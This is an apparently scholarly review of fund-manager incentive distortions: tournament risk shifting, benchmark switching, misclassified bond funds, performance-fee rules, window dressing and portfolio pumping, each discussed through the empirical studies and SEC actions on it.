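In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) treated each calendar year as a tournament among 334 growth-oriented funds, using data through 1991. They divided the funds into winners and losers by their returns up to midyear, then compared each fund's volatility in the two parts of the year. The losers tended to raise volatility more than the winners. The pattern was strongest in the last few years of the data, which Brown, Harlow and Starks connect with the press's growing attention to relative performance.

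Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, made a more specific prediction. They estimated how flows of money into and out of growth and growth-and-income funds varied with the funds' performance from 1982 to 1992. They used this to work out whether a fund with a given return so far that year would attract more money by raising its risk or by lowering it. They then compared the funds' stock holdings in September and December and found that funds had changed their risk in the predicted direction.

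Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the returns analysis with daily instead of monthly data, and the pattern disappeared. Five monthly returns give an imprecise estimate of volatility, with a standard error of about a third of the estimate, compared with about 7 percent for 105 daily returns.

The monthly estimates were also biased, because a fund's return on one day can be correlated with its return on the next. This happens, for example, when some of its stocks trade rarely and react late to news. A correlation of 0.1 makes monthly volatility about 9 percent higher than if daily returns were independent. If the correlation changes at midyear, the monthly figures show a change in risk even though the manager has done nothing. Busse attributes the difference between the monthly and daily results to biases of this kind.

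Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified another problem, sorting bias. Ranking funds by their first-half returns also sorts them by how much risk they took in that half. Suppose two funds normally have a volatility of 15 percent, but during a rising market one runs at 18 percent and the other at 12. The riskier fund will probably be ahead at midyear. If both then return to 15 percent, the leading fund's volatility falls by 17 percent and the trailing fund's rises by 25 percent. A researcher would see the tournament pattern although neither manager was reacting to rank. In a falling market, the same change would produce the opposite pattern. Schwarz argues that this bias explains why earlier studies disagreed, but still found, after correcting for it, that funds behind at midyear raised their risk.

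The behavior is probably real, but it varies with the incentives. According to the survey by Ma and colleagues, Kempf and Ruenzi found that managers also respond to their rank among funds run by the same company. Midyear losers raised risk more than winners in large companies, but less in small ones. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that before 2000, but not after, low performers took more risk toward the end of the year. It linked the change to a flow-performance relationship that had become less convex. Among hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy and institutional investors, *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024) found that laggards drove the overall effect but that the best performers also raised volatility. The numerical example above would produce the same result if nothing made the leaders cautious.

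Clients of funds that raise their risk do not seem to get anything in return. *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* (Huang, Sialm and Zhang, 2011) found that these funds went on to perform worse than funds that kept their risk stable. Funds that stood to gain most from shifting risk were more likely to increase it, and then did particularly badly. If their managers had been responding to good opportunities, one would expect these funds to have done well. Trading costs are an unlikely explanation, because the poor results were concentrated in funds that traded little. But as with herding, managers who raise risk may also be weaker investors, so the gap in returns doesn't measure the effect of the extra risk alone.

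### Choosing an easier index

A fund can also improve its relative return without trading, because it picks the index it shows investors. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost one-third of actively managed, diversified US stock funds named an index that didn't match the stocks they held. For example, a fund that bought small companies might compare itself with an index of large ones. Funds that beat the index they named attracted more money, even after Sensoy controlled for their performance against indexes that better fitted their style.

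An unsuitable index can make a fund look worse as well as better. *Benchmark-adjusted performance of US equity mutual funds* (Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic, 2019) examined 1,281 funds that named the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as their benchmark. Another index would have been a better match for 64 percent of them. When the researchers substituted the better match, about 30 percent of the funds in the top quarter of the rankings fell out of it, but nearly 30 percent of those in the bottom quarter moved up. Managers whose choice of index makes their fund look worse are presumably not trying to deceive anyone. Some funds may name the S&P 500 because it is familiar.

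Changes of index are better evidence of intent, because a fund that switches already knows how both indexes have performed. For *Moving the Goalposts?*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected the indexes named in funds' prospectuses by hand, and they summarize the results in *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Between 2006 and 2018, 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their benchmark, making an average of 2.27 changes each. The added indexes had returns 0.83 percent lower than the funds' existing indexes over one year, 2.39 percent lower over five years and 4.81 percent lower over ten.

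SEC rules let a fund compare its past returns with the new index, as though it had used that index all along. The table applies the average gaps, treated as percentage points of total return, to a hypothetical fund that has trailed its old index over all three periods.

| Total return, percent | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 7.5 | 43.5 | 107.0 |
| Old index | 8.0 | 45.0 | 110.0 |
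| New index | 7.2 | 42.6 | 105.2 |
| Fund compared with old index | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Fund compared with new index | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |

A client who invested $10,000 ten years ago has $20,700 both before and after the fund switches its comparison index. The fund must keep showing the old index for one year, after which it can drop the comparison that made it look bad.

The new index can still look suitable. From 1994 to 2021, two indexes of small US companies, the Russell 2000 and the S&P SmallCap 600, returned 9.5 percent and 11.1 percent a year, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. A small-company fund that earned 10 percent a year would have beaten the first and trailed the second. Over those 28 years, $10,000 would have grown to about $144,000 in the fund and $191,000 in the S&P index. A fund could therefore choose a flattering index even under a rule that the index must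 match its style.

Some funds change their index because they have changed their strategy, and Mullally and Rossi tested whether such reasons could explain the pattern. They compared the added indexes with several sets of alternatives the funds could have chosen, and the added indexes had lower past returns in every comparison. Investment Advisor (2022) reports that over five years the added indexes had returned 5.56 percent less than the index that best matched the fund's strategy. A fund that only wanted a more accurate comparison would have chosen the best match.

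Funds were more likely to switch if they had performed poorly, charged high fees or sold their shares through brokers. In the five years after a switch, they attracted $70 million more than funds that had not switched. An adviser who charges 0.6 percent would earn $420,000 a year on that money. The switch may not have caused the whole difference, because fund companies may have begun new sales campaigns at the same time. The funds that switched continued to underperform their peers, so investors who read the new comparison as a sign of better management were mistaken.

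Mullally and Rossi believe the practice is technically legal. They propose that a fund compare each past return only with the index it named at the time. The fund could still adopt a new index for future returns, but couldn't use it to make its past returns look better.

### Why mismatches have become less common

Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, found that funds with mismatched indexes held 45 percent of fund assets in 2008 and 27 percent in 2020. According to Alpha Architect's summary of the study, *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent*, the share of funds with a mismatch fell less, from 34.2 to 27.2 percent. Large funds must therefore account for much of the improvement. Most of it came from existing specialized funds that switched to an index closer to their style.

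The study proposes market pressure as the cause. Investors learned to judge whether an index was suitable, institutional clients supervised funds more closely, and specialized funds had to compete with each other. A fund that sells itself as an expert in small companies may also attract clients more easily if it names a small-company index. Among funds with broad strategies, a mismatched index didn't make performance look better on average, which again suggests that many mismatches are harmless.

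This decline covers nearly the same years in which Mullally and Rossi found widespread manipulation, but the two findings are compatible. Suppose a small-company fund has long used the S&P 500 as its benchmark, and small companies have done badly for five years. Switching to the Russell 2000 corrects the mismatch and immediately improves the fund's record. A fund that cared only about accuracy would also switch when small companies were doing well. Funds can still flatter their records by choosing when to switch and which suitable index to use. Counting mismatches can't detect either choice, so a decline in mismatches doesn't show that manipulation declined equally.

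### Bond funds that look safer than they are

Active bond funds have a similar incentive. *Credit Where It's Not Due* found that they beat their chosen benchmarks by 3 percent over 36 months, but only because those benchmarks were less risky than the funds. Against better-matched benchmarks, the funds underperformed. Funds seldom changed benchmarks, but when they did, they tended to do so after poor returns, and the new benchmark was easier to beat.

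Investors can't easily check how risky a bond fund is, because the average active fund holds more than 600 securities. Many rely on Morningstar, a research firm that rates funds and classifies them by credit quality. Morningstar asked each fund what percentage of its portfolio fell into each credit rating, from AAA for the safest bonds down to the ratings below BBB, known as junk. It classified funds based on their answers, even though they also had to report their actual holdings to the SEC.

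Chen, Cohen and Gurun (2021), in *Don't Take Their Word for It*, looked up the credit ratings of the funds' bonds. They concluded that up to 31.4 percent of the funds that Morningstar classed as high or medium quality belonged in a riskier class. Their main method showed that about 24 percent of bond funds belonged in a riskier class in the years after 2016.

The misclassified funds' monthly returns appeared to be 0.03 percentage points, or 16 percent, higher than their peers'. They had no advantage over funds with the same actual credit risk. They still received up to 0.38 more Morningstar stars (out of five), charged about 0.08 percentage points more a year, and were about 12 percent more likely to attract net new money. Funds tended to become misclassified after poor returns, and managers with shorter tenures were more likely to run them. Differences between fund companies explained more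 than a fifth of the variation, so individual managers' career worries were not the only cause.

Morningstar rejected the charge that funds had misreported their holdings. The journalist Merrefield (2019) explains Morningstar's main objection in *Are 30% of bond funds riskier than they appear?* An issuer may have a good credit rating even if no agency has rated a particular bond it issued. A fund manager might reasonably count that bond as safe, but Morningstar's formula treats any unrated bond as junk.

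The formula makes this difference very large. It gives AA bonds a weight of 0.56 and unrated bonds a weight of 49.44, and a higher total means a riskier fund. If a tenth of a portfolio is in unrated bonds that the manager considers as good as AA, those bonds add 4.9 to the fund's score, when they would add 0.06 if weighted as AA. Until August 2010, Morningstar used a scale that rose in equal steps. The number of misclassified funds, counted each quarter and added up over the year, rose from 9 in 2009 to 307 in 2011. The new weights could have caused much of that increase even if funds hadn't changed how they reported their holdings.

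The averages in the study also support part of Morningstar's explanation. Funds reported that 1.7 percent of their assets were in unrated bonds, while the researchers calculated 6.5 percent. For bonds rated BB or B, which are junk, the funds reported slightly more than the researchers found. If the disagreement was about unrated bonds, honest differences of opinion would almost always have made funds look safer, which could explain why, as Merrefield notes, 99 percent of the misstatements did so.

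Chen and colleagues replied that their results held when they removed every fund with any unrated bonds. They also found that unrated bonds resembled junk. Among bonds issued with maturities of 3.5 to 6 years, unrated ones yielded an average of 6.4 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for junk and 2.8 percent for those rated A or BBB. The misclassified funds did worse than their supposed peers in months when the junk bond market fell by more than 1 percent, and better in months when it rose by more than 1 percent.

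Morningstar also objected that it awards stars by comparing funds within broad categories, such as corporate bonds, which it assigns separately from its credit-quality classes. Chen and colleagues answered that the misclassified funds received more stars even within the same category. According to PLANADVISER's *Is Bond Fund Misclassification a Serious Problem?*, the two sides were still deadlocked in September 2021. Morningstar complained that the researchers wouldn't share the details of their method, and the researchers replied that they had used Morningstar's data and published formulas.

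These funds' yields, and their returns in bad months, are good evidence that the funds were riskier than their labels suggested, but weaker evidence of deliberate misreporting, since a manager could sincerely overrate an unrated bond. Investors bore the extra risk in either case, and Morningstar could have found it in the holdings the funds had already filed with the SEC.

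## Which fees, pay and ownership rules reduced the distortion?

A mid-year gamble or a flattering index pays off only under certain contracts, so a different contract might remove the temptation. This is hard to test because advisers choose their own fees and pay rules, and an adviser willing to accept a penalty for poor returns probably differs in other ways from one that isn't. The clearest evidence comes from a US law that forced some funds to change their fees.

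### What a gamble is worth under different contracts

Suppose a fund is level with its benchmark in June, and its manager can make a bet with even odds of gaining or losing ten points. On average the client gains nothing. The table shows the guaranteed payment that the manager would find as attractive as the bet. The calculation uses the same risk aversion as the earlier portfolio example (5 per million dollars) and a bonus of $20,000 for each point above the benchmark.

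| Contract | If the bet wins | If it loses | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided bonus | +$200,000 | $0 | +$76,000 |
| The same bonus, with $50,000 of own money in the fund | +$205,000 | −$5,000 | +$74,000 |
| The same bonus, with $1 million in the fund | +$300,000 | −$100,000 | +$13,000 |
| The same bonus, with $1.5 million in the fund | +$350,000 | −$150,000 | −$27,000 |
| Symmetric bonus and penalty | +$200,000 | −$200,000 | −$87,000 |

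A penalty removes the temptation completely. Personal money in the fund does so only if there is a lot of it.

### Symmetric fees and the US ban

In *Performance Incentive Fees*, Starks (1987) compared symmetric and bonus contracts in a model where only average return and variance matter. The symmetric contract brought the manager's interests closer to the investor's, though it didn't necessarily remove every agency cost.

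By then US law already favored symmetric fees. In 1940 Congress had banned most performance fees for investment advisers, on the grounds that an adviser with a share of the gains had everything to gain and little to lose, but it exempted funds. *Performance Based Advisory Compensation* (1992), a chapter of an SEC staff report, describes how that exemption ended. The SEC told Congress that 137 funds had performance fees. Of these, 48 paid a bonus for good results with no penalty for bad ones, and another 45 offered rewards substantially larger than the penalties. In the *Investment Company Amendments Act of 1970*, Congress extended the ban to funds but allowed symmetric fees, also known as fulcrum fees.

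Golec and Starks (2004), in *Performance fee contract change and mutual fund risk*, used the law as a natural experiment. They compared the funds that had to give up their one-sided fees with a random group of funds that had no performance fee and with funds whose performance fees were already legal. A change in the market would have affected all three groups. The first group made different choices about risk from the other two, in the direction theory predicts.

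Later accounts of the result differ slightly. Ma and colleagues report in their survey that risk rose less in the affected funds than in a control group. Servaes and Sigurdsson (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Performance Fees in Mutual Funds*, say that the 35 affected growth funds reduced their risk. Either way, risk fell relative to other funds. Because the funds had not chosen the change in contract, this is good evidence that the contract affected risk, although it comes from a few dozen funds half a century ago.

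The evidence that clients benefited is weaker. The affected funds lost shareholders and assets, while the others changed little or grew. Ma and colleagues infer that investors disliked the ban, but advisers with less to gain may also have put less effort into selling these funds. *Fee Speech* describes one way investors could lose. In its model, one-sided fees cause too much risk-taking, but an adviser's choice of fee also reveals something about the adviser's ability, so investors can be better off overall with the one-sided fee.

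### How symmetric fees worked in practice

*Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001) examines the US funds that chose symmetric fees. In 1999, only 108 of the 6,716 stock and bond funds had such fees, but they held 10.5 percent of the assets.

All of these funds capped the adjustment, which brings back some of the temptation to gamble. In one example from the study, the fee is 1 percent of assets, plus or minus a tenth of the fund's gap to its benchmark, up to a gap of four points, so it stays between 0.6 and 1.4 percent. An adviser whose fund is six points behind already receives the minimum. If the adviser makes the ten-point bet, the fund finishes either four points ahead, with a fee of 1.4 percent, or sixteen points behind, with the fee still at 0.6 percent. The bet raises the expected fee from 0.6 to 1.0 percent. For a fund six points ahead, the same bet lowers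 the expected fee from 1.4 to 1.0 percent.

The funds behaved accordingly. Elton and colleagues ranked stock funds with a three-year evaluation period after two years. Over the third year, the worst-performing fifth raised their variance around the benchmark by almost one and a half times the average increase, and the best-performing fifth by less than a seventh of it. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, but it was clearer when the researchers split the three years in half.

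Clients still did better in these funds than in similar funds without performance fees. The funds' alpha was 0.084 percentage points a month higher, or about one point a year. Lower expenses explained 0.036 points of the monthly difference, and better stock selection explained the rest. But the average performance adjustment to advisers' fees was close to zero, because the funds took slightly less market risk than their benchmarks in a decade when markets rose.

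The better stock selection is surprising given the theory. Stoughton argued in 1993 that managers put in too little effort when their fees rise in a straight line with returns. According to *Incentive Contracts*, by Li and Tiwari, this happens because a manager can cancel a stronger incentive by trading less, which is much the same reason Admati and Pfleiderer give. Li and Tiwari conclude that the contract should also include a bonus measured against a suitable benchmark.

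Elton and colleagues' result doesn't refute this argument. Skilled managers may be more willing to accept a penalty, in which case the fee attracted skilled managers without making them work harder. Limits on trading, which Dybvig and Farnsworth's model requires, could also stop managers from canceling the incentive.

### One-sided fees where they are legal

Critics of the US ban say it makes active funds too expensive. Registered Funds Alert (2019), a law firm's newsletter, gives the example of an adviser who wants 1.25 percent for beating the benchmark by five points. If the fee can't fall below zero, a symmetric contract must charge at least 0.625 percent for matching the benchmark. A one-sided contract could charge 0.25 percent, which is closer to the price of an index fund, and add 1 percent for beating the benchmark by five points.

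European rules allow performance fees, but funds that charged them earned lower returns than other funds. Servaes and Sigurdsson examined equity funds sold in Europe from 2001 to 2011. Just over 7 percent charged performance fees, some of them symmetric, and the median fee was 20 percent of the excess return. After costs and risk adjustment, these funds trailed the others by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year. Higher expenses explained more than half of the gap. The gap remained when the researchers compared funds run by the same manager, some with performance fees and some without, so differences in skill don't explain it.

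The worst results came from funds that could collect a performance fee too easily. Some only had to earn a positive return, while others had to beat a low fixed rate or an easy index. A few changed the terms after a bad year to make the next fee easier to earn. But funds with performance fees were no more volatile overall than funds without them, and those behind at midyear didn't generally take more risk. In Europe, then, clients lost more through high fees than through the excessive risk-taking that Congress had feared.

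### One-sided bonuses for portfolio managers

The US ban applies to the adviser's fee. Ma and colleagues note in their study of managers' pay that the ban doesn't restrict what advisers pay their own employees. An adviser on a flat fee can therefore still give a portfolio manager a one-sided bonus.

Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019), in *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?*, treat such a bonus as an option, whose value increases with volatility. Volatility adds the most value when the fund is level with its benchmark. In the example above, the ten-point bet adds $100,000 to the expected bonus of a manager who is level. It adds nothing for a manager ten points ahead, who finishes either twenty points ahead or level. It also adds nothing for a manager ten points behind, who at best draws level.

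They tested this prediction on 3,265 US equity funds from 2000 to 2013, dividing each fund's tracking error in the second half of the year by its tracking error in the first half. As predicted, funds near their benchmark at midyear raised their risk most, except for some that were extremely far behind. The pattern was strongest where the manager's contract named a clear benchmark and absent where pay didn't depend on performance. They couldn't reproduce the result when they assigned benchmarks to funds at random.

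To test whether the bonus caused the behavior, Lee and colleagues matched funds that had performance pay with funds that didn't on size, age, costs, flows, past return, volatility and other characteristics. The difference in behavior remained. But matching can't account for unmeasured characteristics, and advisers don't decide at random which managers get bonuses. Ma and colleagues found that performance pay was 4.1 percentage points less common in funds whose returns were one standard deviation more volatile, as Holmström's pay formula predicts.

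The effect was also small. The estimates in an earlier version, *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, imply that being ten points away from the benchmark lowers the risk ratio by about 0.01 for the median fund, averaged across funds ahead of and behind it. For a fund with a tracking error of 5 points in the first half, that would lower tracking error in the second half by about 0.05 points.

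The same version estimates that risk-shifting costs investors $26 billion a year. The researchers took the 20% of funds whose risk had risen most and multiplied their assets by the poor returns that Huang and colleagues had found among such funds. The figure is not a good estimate of what bonuses cost investors, because it counts every increase in risk, whether or not a bonus caused it, and attributes all of the poor performance to those increases.

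### Managers' own money

A manager with personal savings in the fund shares the client's losses. A survey by Ma and colleagues cites a 2007 study by Khorana, Servaes and Wedge, which found that nearly half of managers owned shares in their fund and that higher ownership was associated with higher future returns. The survey also cites a study that found better performance and less trading when a fund's manager owned more than $100,000 of its shares.

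Ma and Tang found in 2019 that managers with larger stakes in their own funds also took less of the risk that option-like rewards encourage. Lee and colleagues found less mid-year risk-shifting among such managers, using ownership data from 2007 to 2013. Other researchers report that these managers avoid lottery-like stocks.

The findings agree with one another, but they don't establish that ownership improves behavior, because managers choose how much to invest, and those who expect their fund to do well have good reason to buy more of it. The first table also suggests that small stakes do little. Most of the stakes that Khorana and colleagues found were modest, and a $50,000 stake lowers the value of the gamble by only about $2,000. A very large stake may make a manager too cautious, because someone with most of their wealth in one fund may refuse risks that a client with other savings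 would welcome.

Owning part of the advisory firm is different because the owner gains from fees as well as returns. Advisers seem to treat such a stake as a substitute for a bonus. Ma and colleagues found that managers with a stake in their employer were 28.1 percentage points less likely to receive performance pay.

### Longer evaluation windows

A longer evaluation window reduces the effect of luck. If a manager's yearly alpha varies by five points through luck alone, the three-year average varies by 2.9. It can also discourage gambling. When each bonus depends on the past three years, a bad bet stays in the calculation for two more years and may cancel bonuses the manager would otherwise have earned.

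The evaluation windows in Ma and colleagues' data average three years, but this overstates how long-term the contracts are. Lee and colleagues report that well over 90 percent of the contracts they read also based a significant part of the bonus on a single year. About 30 percent of managers have some deferred pay, which means their firms hold part of their money for longer but don't necessarily judge them over a longer period.

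Direct evidence on the effect of longer evaluation windows is thin. In the earlier version of their paper, Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis as if managers were judged over two years, comparing returns over the first eighteen months with risk in the last six. The estimated effect was about a third as large as with a one-year window. They see this as support for the view that long horizons discourage gambling. But they analysed the same funds under a different assumption and didn't compare managers on long contracts with managers on short ones. The two-year estimate could be smaller because most of these managers were focused on their annual bonus.

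### Rival funds or an index

An adviser can judge a manager's performance against rival funds or an index. Ma and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Evans, Gómez, Ma and Tang, whose model predicts that managers work harder when they are judged against rivals. In the study's data, managers whose bonuses depended on comparison with rivals earned higher returns before fees. Advisers who used this comparison also tended to serve more sophisticated investors and were more likely to sell to them directly. Those investors may have demanded better management whatever the bonus rule, so the comparison may not have caused the higher returns.

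Comparing a fund with its rivals can set an easy target, because published fund returns are net of expenses and the average active fund trails its index. Managers may also influence the choice of this comparison. In Elton and colleagues' sample, 20 of the 80 funds with in-house managers set their fees by comparison with other funds, but none of the 28 with outside managers did. In-house managers were often partners in the firms that wrote the contracts.

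The second drawback is herding. If the benchmark is the average rival portfolio, the safe choice is to hold what rivals hold. Comparing managers with their rivals also doesn't stop them from gambling. Lee and colleagues found similar risk-shifting when they replaced each fund's index with the average of the largest funds in its category.

### Strong incentives against herding

Some advisers charge the same percentage on all of a fund's assets, while others charge a lower percentage on assets above a certain level and so gain less from growth. Suppose two advisers each charge 0.6 percent on the first $1 billion, but the second charges only 0.4 percent on anything above that. If a $1 billion fund attracts another $100 million, the first adviser earns an extra $600,000 a year and the second $400,000, so the first has more reason to try to stand out.

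Dass, Massa and Patgiri found in 2008 that funds with stronger incentives of this kind were less likely to follow other investors into stocks in a speculative bubble. According to Ma and colleagues, a later study by two of the same researchers found that such funds also earned higher risk-adjusted returns, but took more risk and were less likely to survive. Both studies compare funds that already had different contracts, so the results may reflect bolder advisers' preference for the flat percentage.

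A larger share of the gains may encourage managers to depart from the crowd, but the threat of dismissal, also a strong incentive, seems to encourage them to stay with it. *Risk of Outsourcing* (2026) studies funds run by outside advisers, who are more likely to lose a fund after poor results. The median adviser in its sample runs only one fund, so dismissal can end most of the adviser's income. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that funds run by outside advisers herd more than those run in-house.

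### A score that is harder to manipulate

A client could change the score instead of the reward. A common score is the Sharpe ratio, a fund's average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. It counts unusually large gains as risk, just like losses, so a manager can improve it by giving up those gains.

In 2007 Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch proposed a measure designed to prevent this:

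Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{ (1/T) × Σ [(1 + r_t) / (1 + r_f,t)]^(1 − ρ) }

Here T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years, r_t is the fund's return in period t, and r_f,t is the return on cash. The number ρ sets how heavily the measure penalizes risk. Goetzmann and colleagues choose it so that a manager with no special information can't expect to improve the score by departing from the benchmark. The score is roughly the guaranteed yearly return above cash that an investor with that degree of risk aversion would like as much as the fund.

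For example, suppose cash earns nothing and a fund returns −10, 10, 10 and 50 percent over four years. The manager could sell the right to all gains above 10 percent for two percentage points a year. That is far too little, since the buyer receives an average of ten points a year. The table uses ρ = 3.

| | Yearly returns, percent | Sharpe ratio | Θ | $10,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping all gains | −10, 10, 10, 50 | 0.69 | 9.1% | $16,335 |
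| Selling gains above 10 percent | −8, 12, 12, 12 | 0.81 | 5.6% | $12,925 |

The sale raises the Sharpe ratio by 17 percent and costs the client $3,410. Θ falls, because a change in any year's return always moves it in the same direction.

The measure still depends on the returns a fund reports. A fund that sells insurance against a market crash collects premiums and has an excellent Θ until the crash comes. A fund that overstates the value of assets that rarely trade will also score too well. The 2007 result concerns only the mathematics of the score, so it can't show how managers would behave if their pay depended on that score.

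### The designs ranked by strength of evidence

The ranking reflects how well the evidence isolates the effect of each design, not how large or useful that effect is.

| Design | Basis of the evidence | Apparent benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Banning one-sided adviser fees | A change in law, with two comparison groups | Less risk than in other funds | Affected funds lost investors |
| 2. No performance bonus for the manager | Matched funds with and without performance pay | Slightly less mid-year gambling | May weaken effort |
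| 3. Manager's own money in the fund | Several studies that agree, but managers choose their stakes | Higher returns, less gambling | Small stakes do little; large ones may cause caution |
| 4. Symmetric fees that advisers chose | Comparison with similar funds | Better stock selection, lower expenses | More risk after poor results |
| 5. Flat-percentage adviser fees | Comparison of funds with different fee schedules | Less herding into bubble stocks | More risk, lower survival |
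| 6. Comparison with rival funds | A model and a comparison of funds | Higher returns before fees | Sometimes an easier target; may encourage herding |
| 7. Longer evaluation windows | The same funds, analyzed over a longer period | Possibly less gambling | Annual bonuses may undo the benefit |
| 8. Manipulation-proof measure | Mathematics only | Removes some ways to inflate a score | Misses hidden risks and misreported returns |

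## Which kinds of monitoring reduced the distortion, and which moved it elsewhere?

Even a manipulation-proof measure relies on the returns a fund reports, so someone has to check what the manager is doing. Investors can read the holdings that funds must publish, regulators can examine trades, and colleagues can watch each other. But a manager who knows what others are checking may shift the distortion to something they aren't checking, which is called displacement. So even if the monitored behavior becomes less common, that doesn't prove clients are better off.

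### Disclosure and window dressing

Funds publish their holdings as of fixed dates, so managers know in advance which day's portfolio clients will see. Suppose a fund begins the quarter with $50 million in each of two stocks, A and B. A falls 10 percent and B rises 4 percent, so the fund loses 3 percent. On the last day, the manager sells A and puts the $45 million into C, which has risen 20 percent that quarter. Clients then see a portfolio of B and C that would have earned 10.9 percent if the fund had held it all quarter. They have still lost 3 percent, plus trading costs.

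In 1991, Lakonishok and coauthors looked for this kind of window dressing among pension fund managers and found that the managers sold more losing stocks in the last quarter of the year. According to Ma and colleagues, Lakonishok and coauthors explained this as an attempt to look skilled and avoid losing clients. Tax savings, which lead many investors to sell losing stocks in December, are an unlikely reason because US pension funds generally pay no tax on their gains.

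Musto's 1999 study of money market funds, which hold short-term debt, compared the portfolios that funds disclosed twice a year with weekly portfolios that they didn't disclose. The funds held more low-risk government securities around disclosure dates than at other times, and the difference was larger for funds with poor recent results.

These studies don't explain why only some managers would window dress, since all of them would have a reason to if it fooled investors and none would if it didn't. Agarwal, Gay and Ling, in *Window dressing in mutual funds*, propose that it is a gamble. Investors learn a fund's return at the end of the quarter, but may not see its holdings until 60 days later. If the fund does well during those 60 days, a list full of winning stocks suggests that the manager has become better at choosing them, but if the fund does badly, investors suspect window dressing.

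To test this, Agarwal and colleagues examined 59,060 quarterly reports from 2,623 US stock funds between 1998 and 2008. One of their measures is the return the disclosed portfolio would have earned over the quarter, after costs, minus the fund's actual return. In the example above, the gap is 13.9 percentage points before costs. Funds with signs of window dressing attracted more money than other funds if they did well during the delay, and less if they did badly. Their managers tended to have poor past results and little skill, so they had less to lose from a gamble.

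A large gap could also come from momentum trading, a strategy of buying recent winners in the hope they keep rising. But a momentum trader would buy them throughout the quarter, whereas the suspected window dressers bought more of them in its final month. Hu and coauthors, who studied institutions' trades, concluded that window dressing isn't widespread. Agarwal and colleagues reply that only some funds do it, and that data on whole fund companies can hide them.

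Managers who window-dressed had higher trading costs and worse later returns, but weak managers would probably have done badly anyway. Pressure on managers can have mixed effects. A study that Ma and colleagues cite found that when US states made it easier to enforce non-compete clauses, which restrict moves to rival firms, managers performed better and took less risk but did more window dressing.

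### The cost of more frequent disclosure

In 2004 the SEC began requiring funds to disclose their holdings four times a year instead of twice. Agarwal, Mullally, Tang and Yang (2015), whose results Ma and colleagues summarize, found that the stocks the funds disclosed became easier to trade but that well-informed funds performed worse. A manager may need weeks to build a large position without driving up the price. If the fund must disclose its holdings before the manager finishes buying, others can copy the idea. Copycat funds, which buy what active funds have just disclosed, have earned returns comparable to those of the funds they copy.

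Well-informed funds responded by moving into stocks that are easier to trade and completing their purchases faster. A 2022 study by Gormley, Kaplan and Verma found that funds also hurried to finish existing positions before the end of the quarter and waited until the next quarter to start new ones. These changes protect a manager's research but can keep the manager from trading at the best time for clients.

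Quarterly disclosure gives fund managers four chances a year to disguise their portfolios before reporting, compared with two under semiannual disclosure. Daily disclosure would leave no date to prepare for, but would reveal more of a skilled manager's research to rivals. The best frequency therefore depends on whether clients lose more when managers disguise their portfolios or when rivals copy good ones.

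### Portfolio pumping

Portfolio pumping changes the reported return itself. A fund values its holdings at the day's closing prices, so a manager can raise the fund's return just before the market closes by bidding up stocks the fund already owns. Suppose a $100 million fund owns 500,000 shares of a small company, priced at $10. Minutes before the close on December 31, the manager buys another 20,000 at an average of $10.20, and the last trade is at $10.40. The original shares are now worth $200,000 more, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the year's return. If the price falls back to $10 the next day, the gain disappears and the fund has lost $4,000 on the new shares.

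In one SEC case, the firm Schultz Investment ordered 80,750 shares of a thinly traded security at 3:57 p.m. on December 31, 2003. The order made up 76 percent of the day's trading, and the price rose from $5.90 to $6.30.

Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002) found in *Leaning for the Tape* that funds across the industry did unusually well on the last day of a quarter and unusually badly the next day. The price inflation came to about 0.5 percent a year for funds that owned large companies and more than 2 percent for those that owned small ones, whose prices are easier to move. The rise often seen in small stocks at the turn of the year does not explain the reversal, because those stocks usually keep rising on the first trading day of January, when the funds fell behind.

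Carhart and colleagues considered two motives for the inflation: beating the S&P 500 and ranking higher among funds. If managers wanted to beat the index, an unusually large number of funds should have finished the year just above it, but this did not happen. The inflation was greatest among the best-performing funds, which gain most from a higher rank. Stocks held by these funds also rose more than similar stocks, and trading surged in the last minutes of the quarter.

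### Publicity and enforcement

Regulators regard portfolio pumping as illegal, but they have to prove that a manager traded in order to move the price. A sudden rise on the last day isn't enough. An SEC official told InvestmentNews that some managers might benefit from the year-end pattern without trading at all (*SEC probing funds for 'portfolio pumping'*).

Carhart and colleagues circulated a draft of their study in June 1999, and newspapers soon reported its findings. In 2000 the Ontario Securities Commission took action against a pension manager owned by the Royal Bank of Canada, and the SEC set up a task force. By January 2001 it had found 30 to 40 funds with one-day gains of three to five percentage points at the end of a quarter, according to Investment Executive's *Regulators probe portfolio pumping at funds*. That August the SEC censured two advisory firms, ABN Amro and Oechsle International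 Advisors. Financial Planning's *SEC Censures Two Advisors For Portfolio Pumping* reports that the agency called this its first major enforcement action against portfolio pumping.

Pumping then fell sharply. In *Essays on Agency Conflicts in Mutual Funds*, Duong (2008) measured it by looking for stocks that beat the S&P 500 in the last half hour of a quarter and trailed it the next day. He compared the quarter-end figures with those for ordinary days, because volatile stocks sometimes show the same pattern by chance. From 1993 to 2001, pumping added about 0.096 percentage points to the average fund's quarterly return, and 0.21 points for small-company funds. For 2002 to 2006, he found no significant inflation except in small-company funds, where it was less than 0.02 points.

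Trading in the last half hour fell in the stocks that had most often shown signs of pumping, which suggests that managers were placing fewer orders to pump prices. If they had kept pumping and other traders had learned to keep prices down by selling to them, trading should have stayed heavy. Duong also tested whether pumping had become less profitable because stocks had begun to trade in smaller price steps, but an earlier cut in step size, in 1997, hadn't reduced pumping.

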